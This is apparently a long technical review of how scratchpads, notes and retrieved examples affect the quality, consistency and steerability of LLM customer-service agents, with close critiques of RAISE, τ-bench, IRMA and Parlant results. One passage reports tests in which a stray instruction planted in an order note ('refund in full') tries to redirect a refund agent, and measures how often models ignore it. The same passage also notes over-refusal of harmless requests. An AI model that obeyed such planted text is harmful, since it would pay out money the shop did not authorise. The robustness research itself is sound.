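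To train and test the agent, Liu and colleagues selected suitable conversations from real chats about property and cut them into scenes, each made up of a buyer's query and the context for answering it. A chat log doesn't record what a consultant was thinking or looking up, so they used GPT-4 to help fill in the missing reasoning. They then created more scenes to cover a wider range of situations, bringing the total to 948. They used 848 to fine-tune Qwen-14B-Chat, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, and kept 100 for testing.

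The RAISE experiment compared five agents: one that acts without writing thoughts ("Act-Only"), ReAct, ReAct with a scratchpad, ReAct with examples, and RAISE, which has both the scratchpad and the examples. Each agent ran once with GPT-4, which got its instructions only through the prompt, and once with the fine-tuned Qwen. Human raters scored the replies 0, 1 or 2 each for specificity, factuality, coherence and naturalness, for a maximum total of 8.

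### A ranking that holds for one model

| Agent | GPT-4, prompted: quality | Naturalness | Tool calls per query | Qwen-14B, fine-tuned: quality | Naturalness | Tool calls per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act-Only | 7.37 | 1.87 | 1.29 | 7.11 | 1.92 | 0.66 |
| ReAct | 7.57 | 1.79 | 1.00 | 7.52 | 1.92 | 0.88 |
| ReAct + scratchpad | 7.50 | 1.65 | 0.96 | 7.61 | 1.96 | 0.61 |
| ReAct + examples | 7.72 | 1.93 | 1.10 | 7.66 | 1.95 | 0.33 |
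| RAISE (both) | 7.69 | 1.85 | 0.80 | 7.71 | 1.98 | 0.26 |

Liu and colleagues rank RAISE first, followed by examples alone, the scratchpad alone, ReAct and Act-Only, but this order holds for the fine-tuned Qwen and not for GPT-4. With GPT-4, examples alone beat RAISE, and the scratchpad alone did worse than no memory. The scratchpad lowered naturalness from 1.79 to 1.65, which outweighed its small gains in factuality and coherence. Perhaps GPT-4 tended to recite the notes, while Qwen had learned a consultant's phrasing from the training scenes, but the published scores can't confirm this. An agent with neither a scratchpad nor fine-tuning got the highest score in the experiment, 7.72.

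The differences are also small. If each of the 100 test scenes received one set of ratings, the gap between 7.66 and 7.71 comes to five rating points out of a possible 800. The paper gives no error margins, but the averages allow a rough estimate. Suppose every rating was a 1 or a 2. A metric with mean $m$ then has variance $(m-1)(2-m)$, and the standard error of the difference between two agents' totals is

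$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\big[(m_i-1)(2-m_i) + (m'_i-1)(2-m'_i)\big]}$$

where $m_i$ and $m'_i$ are the two agents' means on the four metrics. For the fine-tuned agents this works out at 0.07 to 0.09. Each step up from ReAct to RAISE (0.09, 0.05 and 0.05) is about one standard error or less, so the order of the agents in between could easily be chance. The full climb of 0.19 is about 2.3 standard errors. GPT-4's loss of naturalness with the scratchpad is about 2.2, so anyone who believes the climb should believe the loss too.

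This estimate treats all the ratings as independent, which they weren't. All the agents answered the same scenes, which probably makes the true error smaller, but ratings of the same reply tend to be correlated, which makes it larger. Determining the net effect would require the individual ratings.

Fine-tuning made a much bigger difference than memory. With the full RAISE design, Qwen scored 6.68 when prompted and 7.71 after fine-tuning, a gain of 1.03. Adding both kinds of memory to the fine-tuned ReAct agent raised its score by 0.19. Most of that came from factuality, which rose from 1.79 to 1.90, while specificity fell from 1.88 to 1.87.

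### Where the missing tool calls went

The efficiency results look more impressive. With the fine-tuned model, RAISE averaged 0.26 tool calls and 3.2 seconds per query, compared with 0.88 calls and 4.3 seconds for ReAct. Most of the time saved must come from the skipped calls, since each saved about 1.8 seconds. Act-Only was faster than either, at 1.9 seconds, because it wrote no thoughts.

But the way Liu and colleagues constructed the scenes could produce such a drop by itself. They left the notes and examples empty in 20 percent of cases, put part of the needed information in 30 percent, and put all of it in 50 percent. An agent whose prompt already contains the answer doesn't need to look it up. If the test scenes had the same mix, removing the lookups from half of them would bring 0.88 down to 0.44. So the result shows that a model can learn to use information in its prompt. The saving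 in real use depends on how often a live scratchpad contains the answer to the next question, which the experiment didn't measure.

Examples alone cut the calls further than notes alone, to 0.33 compared with 0.61. This is odd, because an example is supposed to show how to answer a question, while the facts should come from the notes or a tool. The sample prompt for RAISE suggests an explanation. A buyer looking at a particular listing asks when the house was built. The scratchpad contains only the consultant's details, but a retrieved example shows an agent telling some buyer that "this house" dates from 2020, without identifying the house. In the model answer, the agent takes the year from the example and gives it as the answer.

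The year happens to be right, since the listing record elsewhere in the appendix also gives 2020. For any other house, the agent would have no grounds for telling a buyer this. Fine-tuned Qwen's factuality didn't fall when it had only examples (it went from 1.79 to 1.82), so the facts in the test examples were probably correct for the house in question. Past conversations about other houses could not be relied on for correct facts. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (Dobrovsky, Schekotihin and Burmer, 2025) reports a similar problem with sample ReAct runs in the prompt of an agent for chip engineers. The models often copied irrelevant details such as job numbers into their answers, and the team took the samples out.

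GPT-4 saved far fewer calls. With the scratchpad it still averaged 0.96 per query, even though its prompt prohibited repeating any action recorded there. Either it was failing to use answers in the scratchpad or it was checking them. Checking would be sensible if a price might have changed since the last lookup, so fewer calls aren't always better.

### No test of control

None of the seven metrics that Liu and colleagues used directly measures control. They were the four quality ratings, the number of planning steps, the number of tool calls and the time taken. An agent could do well on all seven while disregarding its designers' instructions. For example, the designers instruct the agent in the prompt to encourage buyers to add the consultant on WeChat or meet in person. Designers want to rely on an agent to follow such instructions, and raters could have checked every reply for this behaviour,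 but they didn't score it.

The paper also reports no repeated runs, so it gives no information about predictability. It suggests that prompted models may lag slightly behind fine-tuned ones in "specificity and stability", but it gives no figures for stability, and prompted GPT-4 scored higher on specificity than fine-tuned Qwen with the full design, at 1.95 to 1.87.

The researchers also did not edit a note or an example to see whether the agent's behaviour would change accordingly, so steerability is untested too. This would have been easy to do. Each test scene stops just before a reply, so they could have changed the price in the notes and sampled the reply again. Stopping there also means that the agent never had to continue a conversation from its own earlier replies, although the abstract makes its claim about complex, multi-turn dialogues.

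It isn't clear which part of the design is meant to provide the control. The abstract credits the whole approach, but the conclusion credits fine-tuning. This matters because fine-tuning puts behaviour into the model's parameters, which a designer can't edit as text. RAISE's prompts show this difference. The GPT-4 version includes the worked example about the construction year, while the version for fine-tuned Qwen omits it because the model has learned the pattern. A designer who dislikes how GPT-4 uses an example can rewrite it before the next call. With Qwen, the designer may have to prepare new scenes and train the model again. Fine-tuning could well make an agent both more predictable and harder to steer.

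Still, the idea behind the claim is reasonable. A designer can correct a wrong note, and a sales manager can change how the agent answers a type of question by rewriting a sample answer. It is unclear how reliably the agent responds to such edits. In their abstract, Liu and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary and report only "some advantages" over traditional agents. *The Landscape of Emerging AI Agent Architectures* (2024), a survey from that April, drops these qualifications and states that Liu and colleagues showed RAISE to be better than ReAct in both efficiency and quality. That is true of the averages for both models, but the survey omits that the scratchpad alone made GPT-4 worse.

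### Since 2024

As of the end of 2026, nobody appears to have replicated RAISE or used it as a baseline in a later experiment. The closest thing to a follow-up is another Beike paper, *REAL* (Zhu and Han, 2025), which tested models on 5,316 questions about housing in Beijing. The "memory" in this benchmark is what a model learned about the city in training, so the results don't test RAISE's design, but they do show how Beike's models behave without an external source to consult. When a question included an invented place name, such as a housing estate that doesn't exist, the company's two internal models treated the place as real 61 and 69 percent of the time, compared with more than 80 percent for GPT-4o. The internal model with more knowledge of existing estates did worse on questions about invented ones.

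RAISE's raters gave high marks for factuality, but the scenes came from real chats, and notes or examples often supplied the answer. An agent may look far less accurate when a buyer asks about something in neither its notes nor its tools. Zhu and Han checked their scoring on 1,500 answers from five models and found that human annotators agreed with the automatic judge at least 95 percent of the time. RAISE reports no check of its scoring, and the gaps between its agents are so small that a little disagreement between raters could change their order.

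Later work on property agents has moved towards checking what the agent produces. *HabitatAgent* (2026) criticises most earlier systems for handling a single capability, and argues for managing memory, retrieval, generation and validation together. RAISE's loop has the first three but no step that checks a reply before the buyer sees it. More generally, *Memory Makes the Difference* (Wang, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) notes that research has concentrated on how to store and retrieve memories, and that much less is known about whether different types of memory lead to substantively different replies.

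Unlike the RAISE experiment, *An Auditable Symbolic-RAG-Generative AI Architecture for Goal-Oriented Conversation Orchestration* (2026) checks the agent's record of the conversation after every turn. In 24 property conversations, an agent called Mentomy records whether a visitor has given a budget, an area, the features they want and their contact details. The study compares this record with the one that the visitor's messages justify. The conversations start in different ways. In one, the visitor gives the budget first, so the record reads 1000. In another, the visitor gives an email address first, the record reads 0001, and the agent correctly goes on to ask about the budget.

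Twenty-four demonstrations are too few to establish how reliable the agent is. A correct record also doesn't guarantee that the agent's reply will use it. At the end of the first conversation, the record is 1111, which means the agent has everything, including the visitor's contact details. But the agent's reply thanks the visitor and promises to be in touch soon "if you shared your contact details".

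## Giving the agent a scratchpad

RAISE tested one kind of scratchpad, which slightly raised a fine-tuned model's scores but made GPT-4's replies less natural. Other designers have since tried different kinds, hoping to prevent the sort of mistake that *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues, 2025) recorded.

A GPT-4o agent was handling Mei Davis's full τ-bench task, a return and two exchanges from the same order. The agent looked up the order, offered her the return and the exchanges, and she agreed. It then processed the return, which changed the order's status, and called the exchange tool. The call failed because the shop exchanges items only from orders whose status is "delivered". The agent had that rule and the result of the return in its prompt, but it didn't apply the rule to the order's new status. A scratchpad is meant to place the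 relevant fact next to the relevant rule just before the model acts.

The scratchpad is older than these agents. According to the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), Nye and colleagues proposed it in 2021, when they trained models to write out intermediate steps before a final answer.

### One turn, written three ways

Suppose Davis has asked for the bottle's refund to go on her gift card, and her profile includes one. In *free reasoning*, the model writes notes in its own words before it replies:

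> She wants the refund on her gift card. The policy allows the original payment method or an existing gift card, and she has one. The order has arrived and she hasn't returned anything yet. I need to restate the item, the amount and the card, then wait for a yes.

In a *structured record*, the harness fills in fields that the designer has chosen, mostly by copying tool results:

```
order: W2890441
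status: delivered
item: water bottle, $54.04
paid with: credit card
gift card on profile: yes
returns on this order: 0
refund requested to: gift card
customer confirmed: no
```

With *fixed questions*, the designer writes the questions in advance, and the model has to answer them all before it can act:

```
What does the customer want?
  To return the bottle, with the refund on her gift card.
Which rules apply?
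  Delivered orders only. One return per order. Refund to the
  original payment method or an existing gift card.
Is any information missing?
  No.
Has she confirmed the item, the amount and the refund method?
  No.
What can I do now?
  Restate the details and ask. Not call the return tool.
```

Free reasoning can handle unforeseen requests, but the model may leave out the rule that matters. With the record, ordinary code can copy in the status and the price, as in LedgerAgent, so they match the last lookup. However, the designer has to think of every field, and a model usually still has to work out what the customer asked for. The questions raise certain points every time, but the answers can still be wrong.

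The choice also affects how the designer can steer the agent. If the shop stops issuing refunds to gift cards, the designer of a free-reasoning agent can edit the policy, but the model may not bring the new rule into its notes. With fixed questions, the designer can also add "Is this refund going to the original payment method?", so the rule comes up at every refund. With a record, the harness can print the allowed refund methods beside the requested one. These are good reasons to expect the structured versions to be easier to steer, but most scratchpad experiments have measured success rates without testing what happens when a rule changes.

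### The "think" tool on the airline tasks

In March 2025, Anthropic tested free reasoning on τ-bench by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet a tool called "think". The model calls it like any other tool, with a thought as the input. The software developer Willison points out in *The "think" tool* that the tool does nothing. The harness has no code to run, so the only effect is that the thought stays in the prompt for later calls.

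Anthropic compared this with extended thinking, in which Claude reasons at length before starting its response. It also tried the tool with a longer system prompt that told Claude to list the rules for the current request, check for missing information and verify the planned action. The prompt included two worked examples of such notes, one about cancelling a flight and one about booking tickets with extra bags.

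Anthropic reported pass^k for every k from 1 to 5. Pass^5 mixes competence with predictability, but the first two values are enough to calculate outcome consistency. If the agent solves a task with probability $p$, the variance of the result is $p - p^2$. Pass^1 estimates the average of $p$ over the tasks, and pass^2 estimates the average of $p^2$, so

$$\text{outcome consistency} = 1 - 4\,(\text{pass}^1 - \text{pass}^2)$$

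This formula, unlike the one based on observed success rates, is not biased upward when there are few runs. The five values also show how many of the 50 tasks Claude solved in none, some or all of its five runs.

| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, airline | pass^1 | pass^5 | Tasks never solved | Sometimes | Always | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.332 | 0.100 | 20 | 25 | 5 | 0.50 |
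| "Think" tool alone | 0.404 | 0.100 | 13 | 32 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Extended thinking | 0.412 | 0.160 | 16 | 26 | 8 | 0.51 |
| Tool with worked examples | 0.584 | 0.340 | 6 | 27 | 17 | 0.44 |

The tool alone raised Claude's average success rate but not the share of tasks it solved five times out of five. The number of tasks Claude never solved fell from 20 to 13, and the number it solved only sometimes rose by the same amount. An airline using this agent would get more right answers but couldn't rely on it for any more kinds of request.

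With the worked examples, Claude solved 17 tasks every time instead of 5, which is a large improvement for customers. Yet outcome consistency was no higher than at baseline, because Claude still solved more than half of the tasks only some of the time. The differences in consistency are about one standard error, so they could be due to chance. The test is good evidence that the notes made Claude more competent, but not that they made it more predictable.

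It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the notes. The examples restate some of the airline's rules, such as how many free bags each class of member gets, and Anthropic didn't report a run with the longer prompt but no tool. Anthropic also gives different success rates for k = 1 in the text of its post, with 0.570 for the tool with examples and 0.370 for the baseline. Neither rate corresponds to a whole number of successes in 250 conversations, so they probably come from a different set of runs.

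In the retail domain, where the policy is simpler, the tool helped without any examples. Pass^1 rose from 0.783 to 0.812, pass^5 from 0.583 to 0.626, and outcome consistency from 0.65 to 0.69. Extended thinking did slightly worse than the baseline, with a pass^1 of 0.770 and a pass^5 of 0.548.

Anthropic later added a note to the post, recommending extended thinking over the tool in most cases because extended thinking has improved since its release. The note includes no new τ-bench scores. In the 2025 airline test, extended thinking scored far below the tool with examples, so a designer who follows the advice should probably keep the worked examples in the system prompt and test whether they also help with extended thinking.

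### Notes that never reach the customer

Anthropic let Claude decide when to use the tool, and told developers that adding it had little downside. In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) gave five models a tool with the same description and forced them to use it before every step. Average success fell in eight of the ten comparisons across τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. GPT-5's success rate fell from 74.8 to 69.6 percent in retail and from 50.7 to 42.0 percent in airline, and its retail pass^2 fell from 64.8 to 56.2 percent.

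Most of the agents also became less predictable in retail. Outcome consistency, calculated with the formula above, fell by 0.13 to 0.24 for four of the five models and rose slightly for gpt-oss-120b. Results were mixed in airline, where GPT-4.1's average rose from 44 to 52 percent and its consistency rose too. The individual figures are rough because each task was run only three times, but the retail results suggest that extra notes can hurt.

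One of the retail transcripts suggests a reason. A customer wanted to cancel a garden hose, but the shop could cancel only the whole order. Without the tool, a GPT-4o agent told her this, and she decided not to cancel. When forced to write notes, the agent privately listed what it had to confirm, then asked her only why she wanted to cancel. She gave a reason and agreed to the cancellation. The private note didn't mention the whole-order rule either, so the agent's plan for getting her consent lacked the fact that would have changed her mind.

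Li and colleagues tested this explanation on failed conversations with forced notes. They changed the agent's last message before the customer's decision and let the conversation continue. Padding the message with extra words corrected the agent's first change to the database in 6.1 percent of cases. Adding the agent's private thoughts had about the same effect, at 6.5 percent. The rate rose to 11.7 percent when they added information that a successful agent had given the customer at the same point, and to 16.4 percent when they added information from the notes of a successful run. This suggests that the notes in the failed runs mostly lacked what the customer needed, so showing them to her wouldn't have helped much.

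Most of the rewritten conversations still failed, so missing information explains only some of the damage. A short instruction to keep the user well informed worked better. Across both domains, it recovered 5.3 of the 5.5 points that GPT-4o had lost to forced notes, and 3.4 of the 5.5 that DeepSeek-V3.1 had lost. But this only returned GPT-4o to about its score without the tool. GPT-4o scored about three points higher with the instruction and no forced notes.

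### Restating the request and the rules

Mishra and colleagues moved the note-taking out of the agent. Their design, IRMA, adds three things to each customer message before the agent reads it. Ordinary code adds everything the customer has said so far. One model call adds a checklist of the rules that apply, and another adds a short list of suitable tools, with a reason for each. The agent's system prompt also tells it to ask follow-up questions when it lacks the information it needs to call a tool.

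The IRMA study ran each τ-bench task five times with GPT-4o. The baseline was plain function calling, in which the model simply calls tools. The study also compared IRMA with ReAct and with self-reflection, in which other model calls check a planned tool call against the rules and send back one round of comments.

| GPT-4o agent | Retail pass^1 | pass^5 | Outcome consistency | Airline pass^1 | pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
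|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 0.605 | 0.261 | 0.39 | 0.424 | 0.200 | 0.55 |
| ReAct | 0.518 | 0.226 | 0.41 | 0.396 | 0.180 | 0.53 |
| Self-reflection | 0.511 | 0.183 | 0.48 | 0.448 | 0.200 | 0.46 |
| IRMA | 0.583 | 0.374 | 0.58 | 0.452 | 0.300 | 0.66 |

(The main text of the paper gives IRMA's airline average as 47.2 percent, but the detailed results in its appendix have 45.2.)

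IRMA made the agent more predictable, and in retail it did so without raising the average success rate. The gain in retail consistency is about three standard errors, which is much stronger evidence than the "think" tool test offers. Based on the five pass^k values, the number of retail tasks that the agent always solved rose from 30 with function calling to 43 with IRMA, but the number that it never solved also rose, from 13 to 24. Consistent failures are at least easier to find and fix. A wrong or incomplete checklist could cause them by leading the agent to make the same mistake in every run, although the paper doesn't trace these tasks.

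The agent needed all three additions to reach its pass^5 of 0.30 on the airline tasks. The customer's past messages alone gave 0.16, the rules alone 0.14 and the tool list alone 0.10, all below function calling's 0.20. The messages and rules together gave 0.22. The score also fell to 0.22 when Mishra and colleagues kept all three additions but replaced the instruction to ask questions with ReAct's standard prompt. The restated material therefore added only 0.04 to ReAct's 0.18, and the instruction to ask questions added another 0.08.

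### Questions the model has to answer

The fixed questions in the refund example resemble a design from Emcie, a company that makes Parlant, an open-source framework for customer-facing agents. *Attentive Reasoning Queries* (Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz, 2025) puts the questions into a form that the model must fill in before it responds. The designer can aim the questions at known weaknesses. Because the answers come just before the decision, the rule they repeat is among the last text the model processes.

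In Parlant, a designer writes rules in the form "When X, then Y". The model decides which rules apply, which tools to run and what to say in separate calls, each with its own questions. For every rule, it must answer whether the condition holds, whether the agent has already done what the rule requires, and whether it should do so again. These questions address the common difficulty of telling rules that apply once, such as offering a customer a discount, from rules that hold for the whole conversation, such as a ban on recommending a product. When writing the reply, the model must also state the source of every fact and service it mentions, and try again if one didn't come from the prompt.

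Karov and colleagues ran 87 test scenarios five times each with GPT-4o. The agent succeeded in 81.5 percent of runs without reasoning, 86.1 percent with free reasoning and 90.2 percent with the questions. On the 22 scenarios that tested only the choice of rules, the success rates were 70.4, 80.9 and 84.2 percent. The scenarios that the agent passed only with the questions mostly required it to apply a rule again or to avoid inventing facts and services.

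The advantage over free reasoning comes to about 18 of 435 runs, and the test's design favoured the questions. Every version's prompt contained the same worked examples, but only the version with questions showed the reasoning as well as the answer. In Anthropic's test, worked examples of reasoning were part of the change that made the biggest difference. The company that designed the questions also built the test scenarios, and the published results don't separate steady failures from erratic ones. The questions have a clearer advantage in tracing faults. If the agent offers the same discount twice, the designer can look up its answer to "has the agent already done this?" and see whether the mistake started there.

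### Editing the reasoning itself

Reasoning models write notes before every answer, and with some models a designer can write part of those notes. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes a method that inserts a first-person sentence at the start of the model's reasoning. If the instruction is to avoid commas, the sentence is "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas." The model then continues as if it had written the sentence.

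On IFEval, a test with 500 prompts whose instructions a program can check, the inserted sentence raised accuracy by 3.0 to 6.7 percentage points across four models. R1-Qwen-32B gained the most, but the inserted sentence was only 1.9 points better than a reminder in the ordinary prompt. It made a bigger difference when the input included a stray instruction that the model should have ignored, as a refund agent should ignore an order note that says "refund in full". R1-Qwen-32B ignored 34.8 percent of such instructions with the plain prompt and 50.2 percent with the inserted sentence. With a reminder in the prompt as well, it ignored 66.4 percent, and its performance on the main task hardly changed.

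These experiments come closest to testing steerability because they change one sentence and measure both the intended effect and a side effect. In a safety test, one inserted sentence raised refusals of harmful requests by more than 40 points for three models, while the two larger ones refused under 2 percent more of the harmless requests. A longer, more detailed insertion led to more refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Similarly, a long note about forbidden refunds may make a refund agent also refuse refunds that the shop allows. Sentences inserted in the middle or near the end of the reasoning had less effect than those at the start.

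Measurements of attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text when it produces the next token, suggest why the reasoning is a good place for a rule. The researchers found that, while reasoning, the models attended mostly to their own reasoning and much less to the prompt. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) reports that, while writing the answer, a model generally attended less to its instructions if reasoning had made it worse at following them, and often attended more if reasoning had helped. These are correlations, but they fit the τ-bench results, where notes helped most when the design made the model or the harness restate the rules.

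The experiments used single prompts and small open-weight models, so they don't show how long an inserted sentence would keep affecting the agent during a conversation. Most providers of closed models don't let developers edit the reasoning, so designers who use those models have to put the rule in the prompt, a record or a set of questions.

### Whether a reasoning model needs separate notes

In the largest recent test of separate notes, *TextCraft* (Artiles, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) had 18 current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each play ten games of a strategy game against themselves. One side had a scratchpad of up to 2,000 characters, which the model could rewrite at each step and read at every later one. That side won 61 games, lost 114 and drew five. Only Qwen3.8-2.4T, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 Flash did better with the scratchpad. By contrast, 14 of the 18 models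 played best at the highest level of reasoning tested.

A war game differs from customer service work such as handling returns, and ten games are too few to judge any one model. The game's harness also gives each player a list of where it last saw the enemy's units, so the model's notes could add less than they would in an agent without such a record. Still, the overall result is too lopsided to be luck. GPT-5 also did worse on τ-bench when it was forced to take notes, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to games.

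Keeping a model's own reasoning from one turn to the next is different from giving it a scratchpad. MiniMax (2025), a Chinese AI company, reports that its M2 model scored 87 on τ²-bench when the harness passed earlier reasoning back and 64 when the harness dropped it. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company says that many applications drop the reasoning by accident, partly because a widely used OpenAI interface has no way to send it back. Developers using a reasoning model should check for this before adding a separate scratchpad, because an agent that seems to need one may only be losing its earlier reasoning.

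### Wrong notes, unused notes and their cost

A scratchpad can also preserve mistakes. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a model that did a calculation wrong in its reasoning and never called the code tool, which would have given the right result. In another case, the model reasoned that it couldn't access an online document and gave up without searching for it. If such an error stays in a scratchpad, the model treats it as established fact in every later call, so the harm isn't limited to a single answer.

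Davis's failed exchange shows how a correct note can become out of date. "The order is delivered" was true when the agent looked it up, but the agent's own return made it false. In free reasoning, that sentence would stay in the prompt with nothing to mark it as out of date, whereas the harness can overwrite a status kept in a record after each tool call. A sensible division is for the harness to keep facts such as statuses, amounts and confirmations for the whole conversation, and to keep the model's plans for only one turn unless tests show that the model does better when they are kept longer.

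A correct and current note may still have no effect on the agent's replies. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* warns that a written trace doesn't guarantee that the model's answer follows from it. RAISE's GPT-4 agent kept looking things up even though its notes recorded earlier lookups. A memory-edit test can detect this problem. In a frozen transcript, the designer changes the note "gift card on profile" from yes to no. The designer also changes the profile to match, because otherwise the agent may be right to trust the lookup over the note, and then samples the next reply. If the agent still offers the gift card, the note isn't controlling its behaviour.

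Researchers have studied stiff replies less. No experiment since RAISE has reported a naturalness score, so nobody knows whether newer models still repeat their notes in replies, as GPT-4 may have done. One of Parlant's questions checks whether the reply repeats an earlier message, and if it does, the model has to revise it. Separating decisions from wording may also help, because the model that writes to the customer then needs only the outcome and the facts to pass on.

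All of these designs make the agent slower and more expensive, although shorter conversations can offset some of the expense. IRMA needs two extra model calls for each customer message, but its successful retail conversations were about three turns shorter than those with function calling. In Parlant, one call to each of the three modules produces 170 tokens on average without reasoning, 915 with free reasoning and 1,435 with fixed questions. The fixed questions used fewer tokens than free reasoning only for deciding which rules apply (289 against 405), because most of the answers there are short. A shop could therefore use a few yes-or-no questions on every turn and keep the full set for turns when the agent is about to change an order.

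## Choosing and retrieving examples

Models tend to imitate the retrieved examples in their prompts. Designers can therefore use examples to show behaviour that would be hard to describe in a rule. But if a rule changes and an outdated example still shows the old behaviour, the model may follow the example instead of the new rule.

### How the harness finds a match

The harness first runs every stored query through an embedding model. This turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a customer writes, the harness embeds her message too and compares it with each stored query, usually by cosine similarity:

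$$\text{sim}(q, e) = \frac{q \cdot e}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The harness copies the k stored queries with the highest scores into the prompt, along with their responses.

Suppose the shop no longer issues refunds to gift cards, and Mei Davis asks for hers to go on one. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough here. Let them represent how far a text is about refunds, gift cards and exchanges, so that her message becomes (0.8, 0.6, 0). The pool holds three examples:

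| Stored query | What the agent did | Vector | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can the refund for my mug go on my gift card?" | Agreed, under the old rule | (0.7, 0.7, 0.1) | 0.98 |
| "Can I have the money for my lamp in cash?" | Declined, and offered the original payment method | (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.86 |
| "Can I pay for an exchange with my gift card?" | Agreed, which the shop still allows | (0.1, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.56 |

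With k = 1, the only example in the prompt shows an agent doing what the shop has just forbidden. With k = 2, the prompt also contains the lamp example, which contradicts it. A better embedding model wouldn't help, because the mug query is the closest match. The harness is most likely to retrieve an outdated answer for requests that a new rule affects, because they resemble the requests that the old rule covered. The designer can prevent this by labelling each example with the rules it depends on and having the harness exclude examples whose rules have changed before it ranks the rest.

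Retrieval also depends on which text the harness embeds. If it embeds only the customer's last message, a reply such as "yes, please" will match almost anything. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, embed the task's instruction together with the start of the agent's first observation, which separates tasks that have the same goal but begin in different situations. A refund agent could include the order's status for the same reason. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025), the harness searches again at every step, using the goal, the plan and the agent's latest reasoning.

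### Five examples or five rounds of feedback

Cheng and colleagues used GenCtrl to compare two ways of steering a model, examples and feedback. They asked three small models for a story with a given level of formality, and a separate model scored the result. The prompt either contained only the request or began with five hand-written examples, ranging from "hey man how's it goin" at 0 percent to "Kind sir, please make your way to the terrace" at 100. If the score didn't match the request, they told the model the requested level and the level it had produced, and let it try again until the fifth turn.

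Without examples, none of the three models was fully controllable within five turns, and all tended to write too formally. With examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B were fully controllable by the fifth turn. For these two, one turn with examples covered more of the range than five turns of feedback without them. SmolLM3-3B gained more from feedback than from examples and stayed uncontrollable even with both.

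The examples may have helped partly by explaining the scale. The prompt without examples specified the story's formality as a number but didn't define the number, while the examples showed what five levels looked like. A sentence defining the scale might have produced some of the same gain.

Feedback often made the models overshoot the target, and for Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B this was more noticeable with examples than without. In three transcripts that Cheng and colleagues examined, Qwen3-4B took the nearest example and changed a few words. Asked for 25.65 percent, it turned "Wow I'm so tired" into a complaint about the weather that scored 12.27, and its second attempt scored 25.24. Asked for 96.31 percent, it scored 99.72 and was told it was too formal. It then produced four variations on "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", all scoring above 99.6, and the last was identical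 to the first. The feedback was correct every time, but the model kept to the style of the most formal example.

Editing the nearest example works only if there is a suitable one nearby. In another task, the models had to write sentences with an average word length between 2 and 10 letters. With five examples, Gemma3-4B could reach 61 percent of the range, SmolLM3-3B 18 percent and Qwen3-4B 7 percent. Four of the examples averaged between 3 and 4 letters. The fifth, "Stop redistribution!", was labelled 10 letters but averages 9. The models generally failed on longer words, for which this mislabelled example was the only one. Sentences made of long words are also hard to write, so better examples might not have been enough.

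Every request within a task used the same five examples, so the experiment measures the effect of having examples but not of retrieving them.

### When an agent learns from its own records

Many harnesses store finished tasks and retrieve them later as examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this with three agents based on GPT-4o-mini. One answers clinicians' questions by writing code that searches health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. Each agent started with 100 to 180 records, worked through between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks, and retrieved one to four records per task. The researchers compared four rules for adding new records to the pool:

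| What the harness adds | Health records: accuracy | Driving: success rate | Network attacks: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed pool) | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every finished task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a model judges successful | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Only tasks with a correct result | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything made the health and driving agents worse than adding nothing, while storing only correct results made both much better. The gain for the network agent is about 1.5 standard errors, so it may be due to chance. Using a model's judgement in place of correctness worked well in the health task, but the driving agent then did worse than with the fixed pool. Storing only correct results relies on an answer key, which stands in for a human checker. A shop has no answer key for live conversations, so it would need people to check outcomes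 or accept a smaller gain.

Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to *experience following*, the tendency of an agent's output to resemble a retrieved record's output when their inputs are closely similar. They found the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The correlation alone doesn't prove imitation, because similar questions often have similar right answers. For the driving agent, the paper's appendix describes output similarity as closeness to the correct path, which would measure accuracy rather than imitation.

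Their interventions are more convincing. They kept the records that the driving agent retrieved but replaced its stored outputs with correct paths, and its success rate was higher from the start. When they added random errors to a fixed pool, performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks. The content of the examples therefore affects what the agent does, although these tests measured overall success, not whether a particular edit had its intended effect.

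Experience following allows *error propagation*. Suppose the refund agent sends one customer's money to the wrong card and the harness stores the conversation. The agent repeats the mistake for the next customer with a similar request, and the pool then contains two bad examples. In the driving task, the gap between the agent's own records and the corrected ones widened over time when the harness stored everything. The gap closed when the harness stored only successes, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own successful outputs than with the correct paths. Perhaps its own outputs were easier for it to imitate.

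Another problem, *misaligned experience replay*, occurs when a record looks relevant but doesn't help. For example, a past conversation about returning a water bottle might match Davis's request closely but concern a warranty claim for a leak. Xiong and colleagues deleted a record if the harness had retrieved it at least five times and the tasks that used it had a poor average score. Whether automatic deletion helps depends on how accurately the judge scores those tasks. With the answer key as the judge, deletion raised accuracy from 38.9 to 42.7 percent for the health agent and from 63.3 to 67.7 percent for the network agent. With a model as the judge, it lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7 to 53.1 percent.

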